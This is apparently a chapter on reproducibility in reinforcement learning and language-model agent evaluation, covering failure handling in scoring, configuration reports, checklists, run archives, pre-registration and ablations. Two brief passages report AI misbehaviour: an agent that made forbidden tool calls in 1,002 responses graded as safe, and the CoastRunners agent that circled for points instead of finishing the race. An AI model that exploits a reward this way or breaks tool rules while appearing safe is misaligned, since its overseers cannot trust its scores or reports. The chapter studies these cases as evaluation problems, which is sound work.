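A paper can describe its experiment fully and still leave out how its code turned the runs into a score. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) studied this problem in language-model agents, which complete tasks by writing text and using software tools. They inspected 50 popular code repositories for testing or training such agents, including several reinforcement learning libraries. For each repository, they chose one exact version of the code and traced how it handled runs that crashed, timed out or produced an answer the grader could not read.

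They rated the repositories from 0 to 3:

| Rating | Treatment of failures | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | failures can visibly change the main score | 11 |
| 2 | failures affect the results, but readers cannot tell | 31 |
| 1 | the code logs failures but does not show them beside the score | 9 |
| 0 | the code shows all failures beside the score | 0 |

(The numbers add up to 51 because one repository has two parts with different ratings.)

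FastChat and OpenAI's Evals library both use a language model as a judge, but they handle unreadable grades differently. FastChat drops the answer from the average, while Evals gives it the lowest possible grade. A model whose answers often receive unreadable grades would therefore score higher under FastChat's rule.

Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which different conventions affected a reported result. Of these, 22 concern success rates, nine costs or token counts, and six running time. Only five of the cases are supposed to compare two treatments of the same output, so the list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. One of those five compares SWE-agent with Agentless, which are different agents, so most of the 15.6 percentage point gap between them could be a real difference in ability.

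Their own re-scoring of that comparison separates the two effects. Both agents used the same language model, GPT-4o, to fix bugs in 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. The published gaps imply that SWE-agent solved about 116 tasks and Agentless about 194, which gives these scores:

| Treatment of missing fixes | Agentless | SWE-agent | Gap |
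|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 194/500 = 38.8% | 116/500 = 23.2% | 15.6 points |
| Leave them out | 194/496 = 39.1% | 116/450 = 25.8% | 13.3 points |

The choice of rule accounts for 2.3 points of the gap, and Agentless wins under both rules. But an agent that submitted a fix for every task and solved 24% of them would beat SWE-agent under the first rule and lose to it under the second.

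On τ-bench, in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers, changing only the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Masters and colleagues kept the recorded tool calls fixed and scored them with different graders, which moved scores by up to 16.9 points. One kind of grader checks whether the agent left the database in the right state, and another compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. An agent can reach the right state with tool calls that differ from the list, so the graders measure somewhat different things, and a paper needs to say which one it used.

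Changing the scoring rule had the largest effect on MLE-Bench, where agents enter past data science competitions. The same entries had a pass rate of 34.2% if passing meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal, a difference of 20.9 points. Readers can tell which standard was used if the paper states it. On GPQA and HumanEval, two simpler tests with short answers or small programs, changing the rule moved scores by only 1.0 and 0.6 points. Masters and colleagues suggest that the problem grows with task complexity because there is more to count, drop or combine.

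Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result. It contains the record of every episode, the rule that turned the records into a score, and a list of what the rule ignored. The records also let others ask new questions without running the agents again. In one public dataset, 4,855 responses had passed as safe because of what the agent wrote. When Masters and colleagues checked the recorded tool calls, they found that the agent had made a forbidden call in 1,002 of them.

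### A complete configuration report

A reinforcement learning paper needs the same kind of record, plus a full description of the environment. The following twelve items would let another team repeat an experiment and examine the choices behind it.

1. The tasks, and the rule that selected them. Without the rule, readers cannot tell a random sample from a favorable one. The list should separate tuning tasks from evaluation tasks. Castro recommends that the two sets not overlap, and notes that keeping them apart has become less common.
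2. Every environment parameter, including those left at their defaults. Defaults differ between libraries, as with the loss of a life in Atari games, and they can change in an update.
3. Software versions and the commit, which is an identifier for one exact state of the code. A version number may cover many small changes. The hardware belongs here too, because it can affect results even when the seed is the same.
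4. Wrappers, in the order in which they act. If one wrapper limits rewards to 1 and another multiplies them by 0.1, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1 in that order and 0.5 in the reverse order.
5. The reward version, with its formula or code. Meta-World kept its name when its rewards changed, so a name is not enough.
6. Episode length and training length, with units. On Atari, "200 million" could mean frames or agent decisions, which usually differ by a factor of four.
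7. The discount factors for training and for scoring, because an agent may have learned to maximise something other than the reported score.
8. The search space and tuning budget for every algorithm, including the baselines. These show whether the new algorithm had 20 trials and the baseline had one.
9. The seeds. Their number determines how precise the result is. Their values let others repeat the runs and check that the final runs did not reuse the tuning seeds.
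10. Failed, stopped and excluded runs, with a count for each algorithm and the way they enter the score.
11. The code that computes the score, including the test schedule, the choice of checkpoint, the normalisation and the averaging.
12. The raw score of every run on every task. With these, readers can apply a different metric or give the tasks different weights.

Gorsane and colleagues' proposed protocol for multi-agent research shows why the last item matters. It sets useful defaults, such as ten training runs and a final score from 320 test episodes, and includes reporting templates. But it rescales returns using the best and worst algorithms in the comparison, so adding a third algorithm can change the order of the other two. Because the protocol includes publishing the raw data, readers can rescale the returns another way.

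The table fills in the report for an invented experiment that compares the greedy and exploring agents from the grid world.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 for evaluation and 5 for tuning, drawn without repeats from the 896 configurations in which the step limit allows an agent to reach the goal; sampling seed 7; full list attached |
| Parameters | all five values for each configuration; defaults: obstacles never move, a shortest route is always open, and hitting an obstacle uses up a step |
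| Versions | grid benchmark 1.3, commit 4e1b9c2; Python 3.13; all runs on one type of processor |
| Wrappers | one, which adds the agent's coordinates to its observation |
| Reward | version 2, in which the rewards along a complete route add up to 1 |
| Lengths | episodes of 50 to 5,000 steps, depending on the configuration; one million training steps |
| Discounts | 0.99 in training for both agents; none in scoring |
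| Tuning | 20 settings per agent, with 3 runs on each tuning task (600 runs in total); both: learning rate 0.01 to 1; greedy: share of random moves 0 to 0.1; exploring: bonus weight 0.01 to 1 |
| Seeds | 1 to 3 for tuning; 101 to 110 for the final runs |
| Failed runs | greedy: 0 of 200; exploring: 12 of 200, all from numerical overflow, scored as 0 |
| Score | share of 100 test episodes that reach the goal after training; mean over all runs; script attached |
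| Raw scores | a file with 400 rows, one per final run |

Suppose failed runs count as zero, and the greedy agent averages 0.63 while the exploring agent averages 0.61. The exploring agent's 188 completed runs average 0.65, so it would have won if the researcher had left out its 12 failures. A table of averages would hide this, but anyone with the full report can see that the ranking depends on how the researcher treats failed runs. Leaving the failures out may give a better idea of how well the method works if they came from a bug that is easy to fix, but counting them as zero is fairer if users would meet the same failures.

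A paper must also report the wrapper that gives the agent its coordinates. In some configurations the agent sees only one cell, so without coordinates it would need memory to work out where it is. A team that left out the wrapper would be testing a harder task with the same name and the same five parameters.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

Conferences have tried to improve reporting by making authors fill in a checklist. Pineau and colleagues describe how NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced one in 2019. Both at submission and with the final version, authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each item, such as a clear description of the algorithm or clearly defined error bars. The conference also encouraged authors to share code and invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers. Volunteers signed up for 173 papers.

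The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The checklist alone cannot account for the whole increase, since it was introduced together with the new code policy, and another large conference, ICML, reached 67% that year by encouraging authors to share code. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of the papers. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

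In their answers, submitters marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. So at least a quarter of all submissions were marked this way even though they were not mainly theoretical.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting appeared to rise on eight of ten items but then stayed flat over the year they studied. The comparison probably exaggerates the rise, because readers checked the older papers while authors described the newer ones themselves.

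Authors do not always describe their papers accurately. At NeurIPS, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims to have provided code at submission. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend predicted. They suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since someone who invented the results could also answer "yes" to every item.

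Better reporting is meant to help others reproduce and check results. According to *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), however, most research on checklists measures how much authors report, not whether anyone can then reproduce the results. A comparison can also be unfair even when the checklist is answered honestly. The language-processing checklist includes the number of tuning trials, for example, but an author who gave the new method 100 trials and the baseline only one trial could truthfully answer "yes" after reporting both numbers.

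### Archives of shared runs

Publishing the runs from an experiment can save other researchers much of the work of reconstructing it. Huang and colleagues built Open RL Benchmark for this purpose. By early 2024, it held nearly 25,000 training runs, totaling 72,000 hours. Each run comes with its hyperparameters, the versions of all the software it needs, and the exact command and seed. For runs made with the CleanRL library, a tool takes the run's identifier and prints the commands to install the right software and start the run again.

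The archive also stores measurements taken throughout training, such as the agent's internal errors and the computer's memory use. Other researchers can use these to study events such as a sudden collapse in a single run, which an average over several runs would hide.

For example, Huang and colleagues tested how a change to PPO's estimates of future reward affected its performance. They took existing PPO runs from the archive, retrieved their code, changed only the part they were studying and ran the modified version three times on each of 15 tasks. It did worse than the original on Atari and about as well on the other tasks. They did not need to train the baseline again, and they could be sure that it had the same settings as the modified version.

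The developers of Cleanba, a system for training on several processors, had to do much more work because such data was missing. They wanted to compare Cleanba with earlier versions of IMPALA, an algorithm designed for that kind of training, but the earlier papers had published only smoothed curves, on a set of games that did not quite match the standard 57. The curves also lacked the timing data needed to test whether Cleanba was faster. They therefore ran the older systems again and added the results to the archive.

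Scores reused from old runs may come from a different version of the rewards, a risk McLean and colleagues found in Meta-World. If a run was archived with its full configuration, a researcher can check for differences before reusing its scores. If anything differs, the researcher still has to run the baseline again.

Archives also have weaknesses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that libraries evaluate agents differently and use different names for similar measurements. They also acknowledge that the archive does not track changes to its runs as developers track changes to code. It holds several implementations of popular algorithms such as PPO, so a researcher could choose the weakest as a baseline. Archives can also disappear. The TF-Agents library linked its results to an online service that later closed.

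### Attempts that never reach the report

A complete configuration report describes the experiment the researcher chose to publish, but not the ones they tried and dropped. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards cannot prevent selective reporting either.

In the invented experiment, the researcher drew the tasks at random with sampling seed 7. Every entry in the report would still be true if the researcher had drawn ten sets of 20 tasks, with seeds 1 to 10, and published the set that best suited the greedy agent. Suppose the two agents are equally good overall and the difference between them has a standard deviation of τ across configurations. The greedy agent's expected lead on the published set would then be 0.34τ, about one and a half times the standard error for a single random set.

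The report does make it easy for a second team to run a useful check, by drawing 20 new tasks with its own sampling seed and running the published code on them. The greedy agent's expected lead would then fall to zero. But someone must be willing to do another 400 runs, and the check comes after publication.

Software that uploads every run as soon as the run starts would preserve some dropped attempts, if researchers left it on and published the whole log. Readers would still have to guess which runs were early tests and which were rejected results. They could tell more easily if the researchers had announced the tasks and analysis beforehand, as in pre-registration.

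## Does fixing the tasks before the experiment reduce the bias?

A researcher can pick the six most flattering tasks out of 14 only by seeing the scores or guessing them well. If someone fixes the list without knowing how either algorithm does on each task, the expected lead from selection falls from 0.87σ to zero. The list may still favor one algorithm by luck, but it is as likely to favor the other. Researchers can fix tasks in advance in several ways, each of which leaves them some freedom.

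### A compulsory list from the benchmark's designers

The simplest rule is that everyone who uses a benchmark runs the same tasks. Gorsane and colleagues want benchmark designers to specify the tasks, settings and version that every paper should use. StarCraft researchers had no such list, so they could choose maps after seeing their results. A rule requiring all 14 maps would have prohibited the six-map comparison in which VDN caught up with QMIX.

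With a compulsory task list, researchers still choose the metric, the tuning and the benchmark. Someone whose algorithm does badly on StarCraft can publish results from a different multi-agent benchmark without mentioning StarCraft.

Fixed task lists also become less useful over time, because researchers see scores on the same tasks year after year and keep the ideas that raise them. Gorsane and colleagues collected the best published win rate for each year on 14 popular StarCraft maps. By 2021 it was at or near 100% on most of them, and between 80% and 90% on a few. When every good algorithm wins almost every battle on a map, that map no longer distinguishes between them, so differences in their average scores come mainly from the few unsolved maps. Gorsane and colleagues wonder how far the field has overfitted to these maps, but win rates can't show this because real progress would raise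 them too.

A long list of compulsory tasks is expensive to run. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimated in *Atari-5* that training Rainbow once on each of 57 Atari games takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor, which would cost between $10,670 and $35,759 to rent. Of the 17 algorithms they found with full results on Papers with Code, a website that collected published scores, only one came from outside Google or DeepMind. Making all 57 games compulsory would remove the choice of games, but it would stop most laboratories from taking part.

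### Do designers build in their own preferences?

A compulsory task list moves the choice of tasks from the researcher to the benchmark's designers, who may have preferences too. This is why Castro prefers Atari games, which professional designers made for people to play. Castro thinks many recent suites built for reinforcement learning carry their designers' bias, and that creating a new benchmark to test one particular ability risks adding more.

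Castro does not measure the bias, and Voelcker and colleagues point out that benchmark design has had little formal study. Some cases fit the argument. Gym's 200-step limit on Mountain Car suited neural networks, and the standard pendulum's penalty on torque may have suited only the standard pendulum. The StarCraft challenge and QMIX share several authors, and QMIX came first in the challenge's original results. This doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly, since QMIX may have been the best of the four algorithms.

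Other evidence counts against Castro's claim that independent environments help avoid faulty reward functions. Castro cites a 2016 article by Clark and Amodei on such functions, but its main example is CoastRunners, a commercial boat-racing game made for people. An agent learned to circle a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race, which shows that a score that entertains human players can still be a bad reward.

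Atari is also less independent than it looks. Reinforcement learning researchers picked about 60 of the hundreds of games the emulator can run, then changed the agent's observations and rewards. DQN's inventors, for example, clipped the rewards so that they could use one learning rate for all games. Researchers have therefore tested most later algorithms in environments partly adapted to DQN.

One way to test Castro's claim would be to compare an algorithm's lead on its inventors' benchmark with its lead on benchmarks built by others. SFL, the method that trains on levels an agent solves only sometimes, is a rough example. It clearly led in its inventors' test, but a simplified version had mixed results in the later comparison on walking robots. The tasks and the version of SFL both changed, so this is weak evidence that algorithms do better on their inventors' benchmarks. A systematic comparison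 would need many such pairs of results.

These cases suggest that a designer's profession matters less than whether the designer has an algorithm in the comparison. Designers without one can still make a poor benchmark, but they have no reason to favor a particular algorithm.

### Five games instead of 57

Aitchison and colleagues wanted a list short enough for small laboratories that no author had chosen by hand. They looked for the five Atari games whose scores best predict an algorithm's median over all 57. They began with published results for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had scores on at least 40 games. They then took these steps:

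1. Rescale each score so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 100. Call the result *z*.
2. Take *φ(z)* = log₁₀(1 + max(0, *z*)), so that games with enormous scores do not dominate.
3. For a set of five games, fit the weights *c* in the formula *φ*(median) ≈ *c*₁*φ*(*z*₁) + … + *c*₅*φ*(*z*₅).
4. Measure the error by cross-validation: split the algorithms into ten groups, and predict each group with weights fitted to the other nine.
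5. Repeat this for every set of five games and keep the one with the smallest error.

The 56 eligible games form about 3.8 million possible sets, and the search took an hour on a 12-core computer. The table gives the accuracy of the winning set, Atari-5, and of some alternatives. *R*² is the share of the variation between algorithms that the formula explains.

| Games | *R*² | Typical error in the median |
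|---|---|---|
| Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Name This Game, Battle Zone, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5: the same three, Double Dunk and Q*bert | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10: Atari-5 and five more games | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| Seven games used in an early DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

One well-chosen game predicts the median better than the seven in the early DQN paper. This is possible because many Atari games are closely related. Scores on Alien and Ms. Pacman, two maze games with similar rules, have the highest correlation of any pair.

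A short list can't detect every improvement. Aitchison and colleagues prove that two algorithms get the same score if they differ only on a game outside the list. They also prove that, as long as no weight is negative, an algorithm that does at least as well as its competitor on every game can't get a lower score. This weaker guarantee rarely applies in real comparisons, because each algorithm usually does better on some games.

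An error of about 10% matters little when comparing Rainbow, with a median of 227, to MuZero, with 2,041, but it is large relative to many of the gaps that papers report. For example, IQN's median over the full suite is 237, slightly above Rainbow's, but Atari-5 reverses their order, giving IQN 215 and Rainbow 225.

Aitchison and colleagues also tested the formula on a paper they had not used to fit it. The paper's four algorithms had medians of 109 (C51), 129 (IQN), 133 (C2D, the paper's own method) and 147 (Rainbow), which Atari-5 estimated as 96, 95, 111 and 118. C51 and IQN swapped places, but the paper's conclusion about C2D would have stayed the same. The average error was 18.9%, nearly twice the typical error in the original data. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that differences in environment settings caused the larger error. Another possible reason is that they chose the best of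 3.8 million sets, and cross-validation within each set does not correct for choosing among so many. Atari-5's published accuracy may therefore be slightly optimistic, just as the score of the best of many checkpoints is.

Researchers' remaining freedom is mostly in tuning. The formula works because the 62 algorithms were not all designed around these five games. If researchers develop algorithms on Phoenix and Q*bert, scores there could rise without a matching rise elsewhere. Aitchison and colleagues therefore name Assault, Ms. Pacman and Yar's Revenge as the games to use for development. Atari-5 also predicts scores on the hard exploration games poorly, so it would largely miss a gain like that from exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing such games separately when they matter, which again lets researchers decide which extra games to report.

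With the shorter list, a laboratory can also run each of the five games 11 times in the computing time that one run on all 57 would take. The extra runs reduce the noise between seeds, but not the error from using five games to represent 57.

### Separate tasks for tuning and for judging

Aitchison and colleagues' development games follow an older idea. According to Gorsane and colleagues, Whiteson and colleagues described "environment overfitting" in 2011. They defined it as an algorithm doing well in one environment but badly over the target distribution, which is all the environments in which it is supposed to work. Testing with fresh seeds can't reveal this.

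The remedy is to tune on some tasks and evaluate on others. Castro cites an early Atari example from 2012 that used five training games for tuning and a separate set for evaluation. The split limits how closely a researcher can fit hyperparameters, or the algorithm's design, to the evaluation tasks.

Fixing the tasks beforehand works fully only if the researcher tests on them once. Suppose someone tests five versions of an algorithm on the same 20 evaluation tasks, and the versions are equally good overall. If each version's score varies independently between tasks with a standard deviation of σ, the highest average score will be about 0.26σ too high. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mistake in predictive modeling, where researchers adjust a model after seeing its test score and then report the new score. Researchers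 can do this without intending to cheat, and the finished paper looks as if they had tested only one version.

An author who divides the tasks into tuning and test sets after a few trial runs can put the tasks their method handles badly in the tuning set, where low scores don't count against it. Splitting the tasks at random prevents this.

### Keeping the evaluation tasks secret

Organisers of prediction contests hide the correct answers for the test set so that nobody can tune on it. They publish data for training and score the predictions that teams send in. Hofman and colleagues call this the common task framework.

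The organisers of a reinforcement learning contest have to hide programs instead of answers, which is easy with a configurable benchmark because they can publish the software and keep the evaluation parameters secret. Teams can submit a trained agent, which shows whether the agent copes with unfamiliar levels. Alternatively, they can submit their training code for the organisers to run on the secret tasks. This shows whether the algorithm can learn new tasks without retuning, but the organisers must pay for the training.

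Keeping tasks secret protects less against bias if teams receive a score for every entry, because the highest score among many entries, like the highest among many checkpoints, overstates performance. To avoid this, organisers can judge one final entry per team on tasks that they have never used for feedback.

The organisers still choose the tasks, so they should have no algorithm in the contest. A contest also measures a team's effort, not just its algorithm, so a baseline that nobody tunes will do badly on secret tasks as well as public ones. Once the organisers publish the tasks, later papers that use them face the same problems as with any familiar benchmark.

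### Registering a study in advance

An author without a contest to enter can still make a binding choice by pre-registering it. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes two forms. In plain registration, researchers deposit a time-stamped plan in a registry before collecting data, without needing anyone's approval. Medicine adopted the practice first. A 1997 law required researchers to register drug trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and a general registry opened in 2000.

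In a registered report, reviewers judge the question, methods and analysis plan before the experiment. If they approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. This agreement also reduces publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, whereas plain registration only lets readers notice that a study never appeared. After the experiment, a second, lighter review checks that the researchers followed their plan and that their conclusions are reasonable.

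A plan reduces bias only if someone compares it with the paper. The chapter describes a study by Goldacre and colleagues of 76 clinical trials in five leading medical journals. Researchers are supposed to name a registered trial's main outcome in advance, but many of the reports used a different one. Some of the journals were reluctant to print letters pointing out these changes.

Outside medicine, researchers can often choose when or whether to make a registration public. A researcher could register ten private plans and reveal only the one that worked. Making each plan public as soon as it is registered prevents this.

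### A sample registration

The following plan is for an invented study of the greedy and exploring agents in the grid world. The study tests the claim that a bonus for visiting new cells helps when rewards are rare.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 1. With a reward only at the goal, the exploring agent reaches the goal more often than the greedy agent. 2. Its advantage is smaller when each step of progress earns a reward. |
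| Earlier runs | Both agents on six configurations during development; scores attached |
| Sampling rule | Take the 224 combinations of grid size, obstacle density, view range and episode length in which the step limit allows an agent to reach the goal. Remove the six from the earlier runs. Draw 25 of the other 218 without repeats: the first 5 for tuning, the next 20 for evaluation. Use each with both rewards. |
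| Sampling seed | The winning numbers of a named public lottery, two days after registration |
| Task list | The sampling script is attached. Its output, 10 tuning tasks and 40 evaluation tasks, goes online before training starts. |
| Metric | Share of 100 test episodes that reach the goal after one million training steps, averaged over runs and then tasks |
| Decision rule | Resample the 20 evaluation combinations to get a 95% interval for the exploring agent's advantage. Hypothesis 1 passes if the whole interval is above zero, fails if it is all below, and is otherwise undecided. Treat the change in advantage in hypothesis 2 the same way. |
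| Tuning budget | 20 settings per agent from the attached ranges, three runs on each tuning task; then one setting per agent for all evaluation tasks |
| Stopping rule | Ten runs per agent and task, seeds 101 to 110; no averages until all 800 runs have finished, and no extra runs afterwards |
| Exclusions | None for low scores. Numerical overflow counts as zero. After a machine failure, repeat the run with the same seed. |
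| Permitted deviations | If both agents score below 5% on every tuning task, double the training length for both. If computing time runs out, drop the combinations drawn last. Report any other change with its date and reason. |

Drawing the sampling seed by lottery stops the researcher from trying several seeds and keeping the best, which reporting the full configuration would not prevent. The rule about computing time also stops the researcher from selecting by results. Dropping the last combinations in a random order leaves a random sample, whereas dropping the "uninformative" ones would let the scores influence the choice.

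Writing the plan also lets the researcher check whether the study is large enough. Let τ be the standard deviation of the measured advantage across combinations. With 20 combinations, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of about 0.63τ. To detect 0.3τ with the same probability, the researcher would have to draw about 87 combinations. Reviewers of a registered report could ask for the larger sample before the experiment is run.

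Even if the tasks are registered before the experiment, the author decides which hypothesis to test, which baseline to use and which parameters the benchmark offers. Registration makes these decisions public, but they can still bias the comparison.

### What came out of the NeurIPS workshops

Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. After a 2019 trial in computer vision, the NeurIPS conference held workshops in 2020 and 2021. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain in *The pre-registration workshop* that the aim was to reward good questions and careful designs instead of record scores. Authors submitted a proposal without experimental results, and ran the experiments only after reviewers had accepted it. Hofman and colleagues note that this format, known as "pre-registration" at the workshops, would be called a registered report in other fields.

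The contents page of PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 completed studies, at least two of them on reinforcement learning, but not the number of proposals submitted. For 2021, the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals. Their ID numbers go up to 29, which suggests about 30 submissions. Authors had roughly six months between acceptance and the deadline for results.

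*2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (dblp, 2021) lists only three completed studies from 2021. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, found the deadline too short or abandoned the work. A reader of ordinary conference papers would not learn that those seven studies had been planned. Accepting studies in advance removed one reason not to finish them, but evidently not every reason.

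The workshops published both positive and negative results. *Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Learning of Context Variables* (Eghbal-zadeh, Henkel and Widmer, 2021) reported results that supported its hypothesis. *Playing Atari with Hybrid Quantum-Classical Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2021) reported that none of its combinations of neural networks and simulated quantum circuits achieved meaningful results on Breakout or Pong. The third reinforcement learning study, *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence, 2022), came from the 2021 workshop and set out to compare algorithms in environments that keep changing while the agent computes its next action.

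Later work on the Atari failure shows how much a registered result can still depend on the set-up. *A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts 12 hybrid designs in Lockwood and Si's study and notes that this was a restricted set. It also reports their explanation for the failure, which was that the hybrids had only about 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about a million in the ordinary network. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) then described a hybrid that solved Pong and played Breakout about as well as an ordinary network. Rescaling the rewards and adjusting one learning rate had a notable effect. The earlier failure therefore held for the models and settings Lockwood and Si tested, but not for hybrid models in general. Because they had published it, the later researchers knew what they had to overcome.

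None of these studies tested registration itself, because none had a comparison group that worked without it. No trial seems to have tested whether registering the choice of tasks makes reinforcement learning comparisons more reliable. Researchers could randomly assign teams to register their tasks or choose them freely, then rerun each winning algorithm and its competitors on new tasks. If registration works, the winners' leads should shrink less for the teams that registered.

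### Evidence from prediction studies and psychology

Hofman and colleagues adapted registration to prediction research by splitting it into two phases. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before testing, they record the finished model and any changes to the plan. In reinforcement learning, the second phase would come after researchers tune and freeze the hyperparameters but before they run the evaluation tasks.

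An example shows what the first phase is meant to prevent. Researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social media post would get at least ten reposts. Very few posts do, so always predicting "no" would be right almost every time. When they used the same data and model to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both tasks could publish only the first and present it as a success.

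Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminding to commit to one option instead of listing things they might try. One came to prefer another way of filling in missing values during training but kept to the plan.

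In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the test score was disappointing. Three of the six described steps that involved reusing the test data, which could make the final score too optimistic unless they reported the reuse. Five students saw benefits in registration, including two of these three, so researchers may need training to use a registration properly. With six students and no control group, the study can't show how much bias the template prevents.

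Psychology has far more experience with registration, which it took up after large replication projects had disappointing results. In the best-known project, which Vaccaro describes, 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half as large.

The evidence is mixed on whether registered studies report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. Vaccaro cites three papers as early evidence that they do, but one of them, a 2024 comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, found neither difference, although the registered studies had larger samples. All such comparisons are observational, and researchers who register may already be more careful, as Hofman and colleagues point out, or may study different questions. If registration reduced selective reporting, we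 would expect more null results, but a higher rate could have other causes.

### How far one experiment can vary

Vaccaro's simulation shows how much researcher freedom a registration might have to restrict. It concerns behavioral experiments on language models, not comparisons of learning algorithms. In these experiments, researchers give a model the kind of test that psychologists give to people. The question was whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

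Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. Each version produced a score on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore have used a defensible design and reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring.

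The most extreme of the 2,430 results will partly reflect chance, so the full range exaggerates the effect of the choices. The range is still a problem for registration, because committing to one version in advance prevents researchers from searching among versions but doesn't make that version representative. Vaccaro responds that researchers can register a set of versions and a rule for combining them. The sample plan does this for the grid world by drawing 20 of 218 combinations.

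### Cheap simulations, exploration and familiar games

Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are easy to run, though some researchers object that it is then pointless because anyone can run the study first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro compares this with reviews of medical literature, where researchers can reanalyse published studies as often as they like with little effort, and where registries now have wide support. Vaccaro's template also asks for a history of earlier trials and a statement that data collection has not begun. Researchers can still lie about both, but a public record makes lying riskier.

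The lottery seed protects against bias better than a promise does, but not completely. The grid world is small enough that a researcher could run both agents on every configuration before registering, see that the exploring agent wins on large grids, and then register a random draw from large grids only. The resulting paper could accurately claim an advantage on large grids, but claiming a general advantage would be misleading. Someone else could test the general claim by adding new grid sizes or obstacle layouts after the registration.

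Another objection is that discoveries come from unplanned exploration. Registration allows this as long as researchers label the results as exploratory, and a surprising result becomes more convincing if it survives a second, registered study. Inventing an algorithm involves constant trial and error, so registering every attempt makes little sense. It is more sensible to register after development, when the researcher wants to claim that the new algorithm beats a baseline. One of Hofman and colleagues' students worried that the template would have prevented a past discovery, then realised that the work had been exploratory and wouldn't have needed the template.

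The objection about familiar benchmarks is harder to answer, because researchers have known for years how DQN and Rainbow do on each Atari game. An author can choose games on which the baseline is weak and register the list before running the experiment. In the earlier example, choosing the six tasks on which the baseline does worst gave an expected lead of 0.61σ, and registering that list would not reduce the lead.

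Hofman and colleagues expect standard benchmarks to leave researchers less freedom than open-ended research questions, which is true if everyone runs the whole benchmark. When researchers run only part of it, how they choose that part matters more than when they register the choice. Drawing the games at random doesn't remove the influence of published scores that have already shaped their algorithm. A configurable benchmark has an advantage here because it can generate tasks nobody has run before.

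## What can ablations show, and when do they mislead?

A comparison on tasks fixed in advance can show that a new algorithm beats a baseline, but not why. The two often differ in several ways, and researchers usually credit the gain to one of them. They run ablations to find out which differences produced the gain.

### Removing a component and adding one

An ablation usually takes a working algorithm apart one piece at a time:

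1. List the components that distinguish the new algorithm from the baseline.
2. Build a version without one of them, and put back whatever the baseline does in its place.
3. Train this version on the same tasks as the full algorithm, with the same number of runs.
4. Subtract its score from the full algorithm's score. The difference is what the component contributed.
5. Restore the component and repeat with the next one.

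Researchers can also add each component alone to the plain baseline and measure the gain. Removal and addition give the same answer only if the components' effects are additive.

Suppose an agent has two components, a bonus for visiting new cells and a memory that replays rare rewards more often. The table gives success rates for two invented cases, one where the components do overlapping jobs and one where they depend on each other.

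| Version | Overlapping | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 40% | 40% |
| Bonus only | 70% | 40% |
| Replay only | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 70% | 80% |
| Gain from adding the bonus / replay to the plain agent | 30 / 20 points | 0 / 10 points |
| Loss from removing the bonus / replay from the full agent | 10 / 0 points | 30 / 40 points |

When replay and the bonus have overlapping functions, adding components makes both look useful, but removing them makes only the bonus look useful. When the two depend on each other, adding components makes only replay look useful, but removing them makes both look useful. A researcher who wants to call the bonus essential or useless can often support that claim by choosing whether to add or remove components.

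The disagreement has a simple measure, the interaction:

*I* = both − bonus only − replay only + neither

*I* is −20 points in the overlapping case and +30 in the dependent one. The loss from removing either component equals the gain from adding it plus *I*. With two components, *I* shifts both contributions equally, so the component that matters more is the same whether we measure by removal or addition, though a component can have an effect by one measure and none by the other.

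With three components, adding and removing them can even produce different rankings. If two components do the same job and each adds 30 points alone, while a third always adds 10, the third ranks last when each is added alone. It ranks first when each is removed alone, because removing either of the other two loses nothing while its duplicate remains. Testing every combination would reveal this, but *k* components have 2ᵏ combinations.

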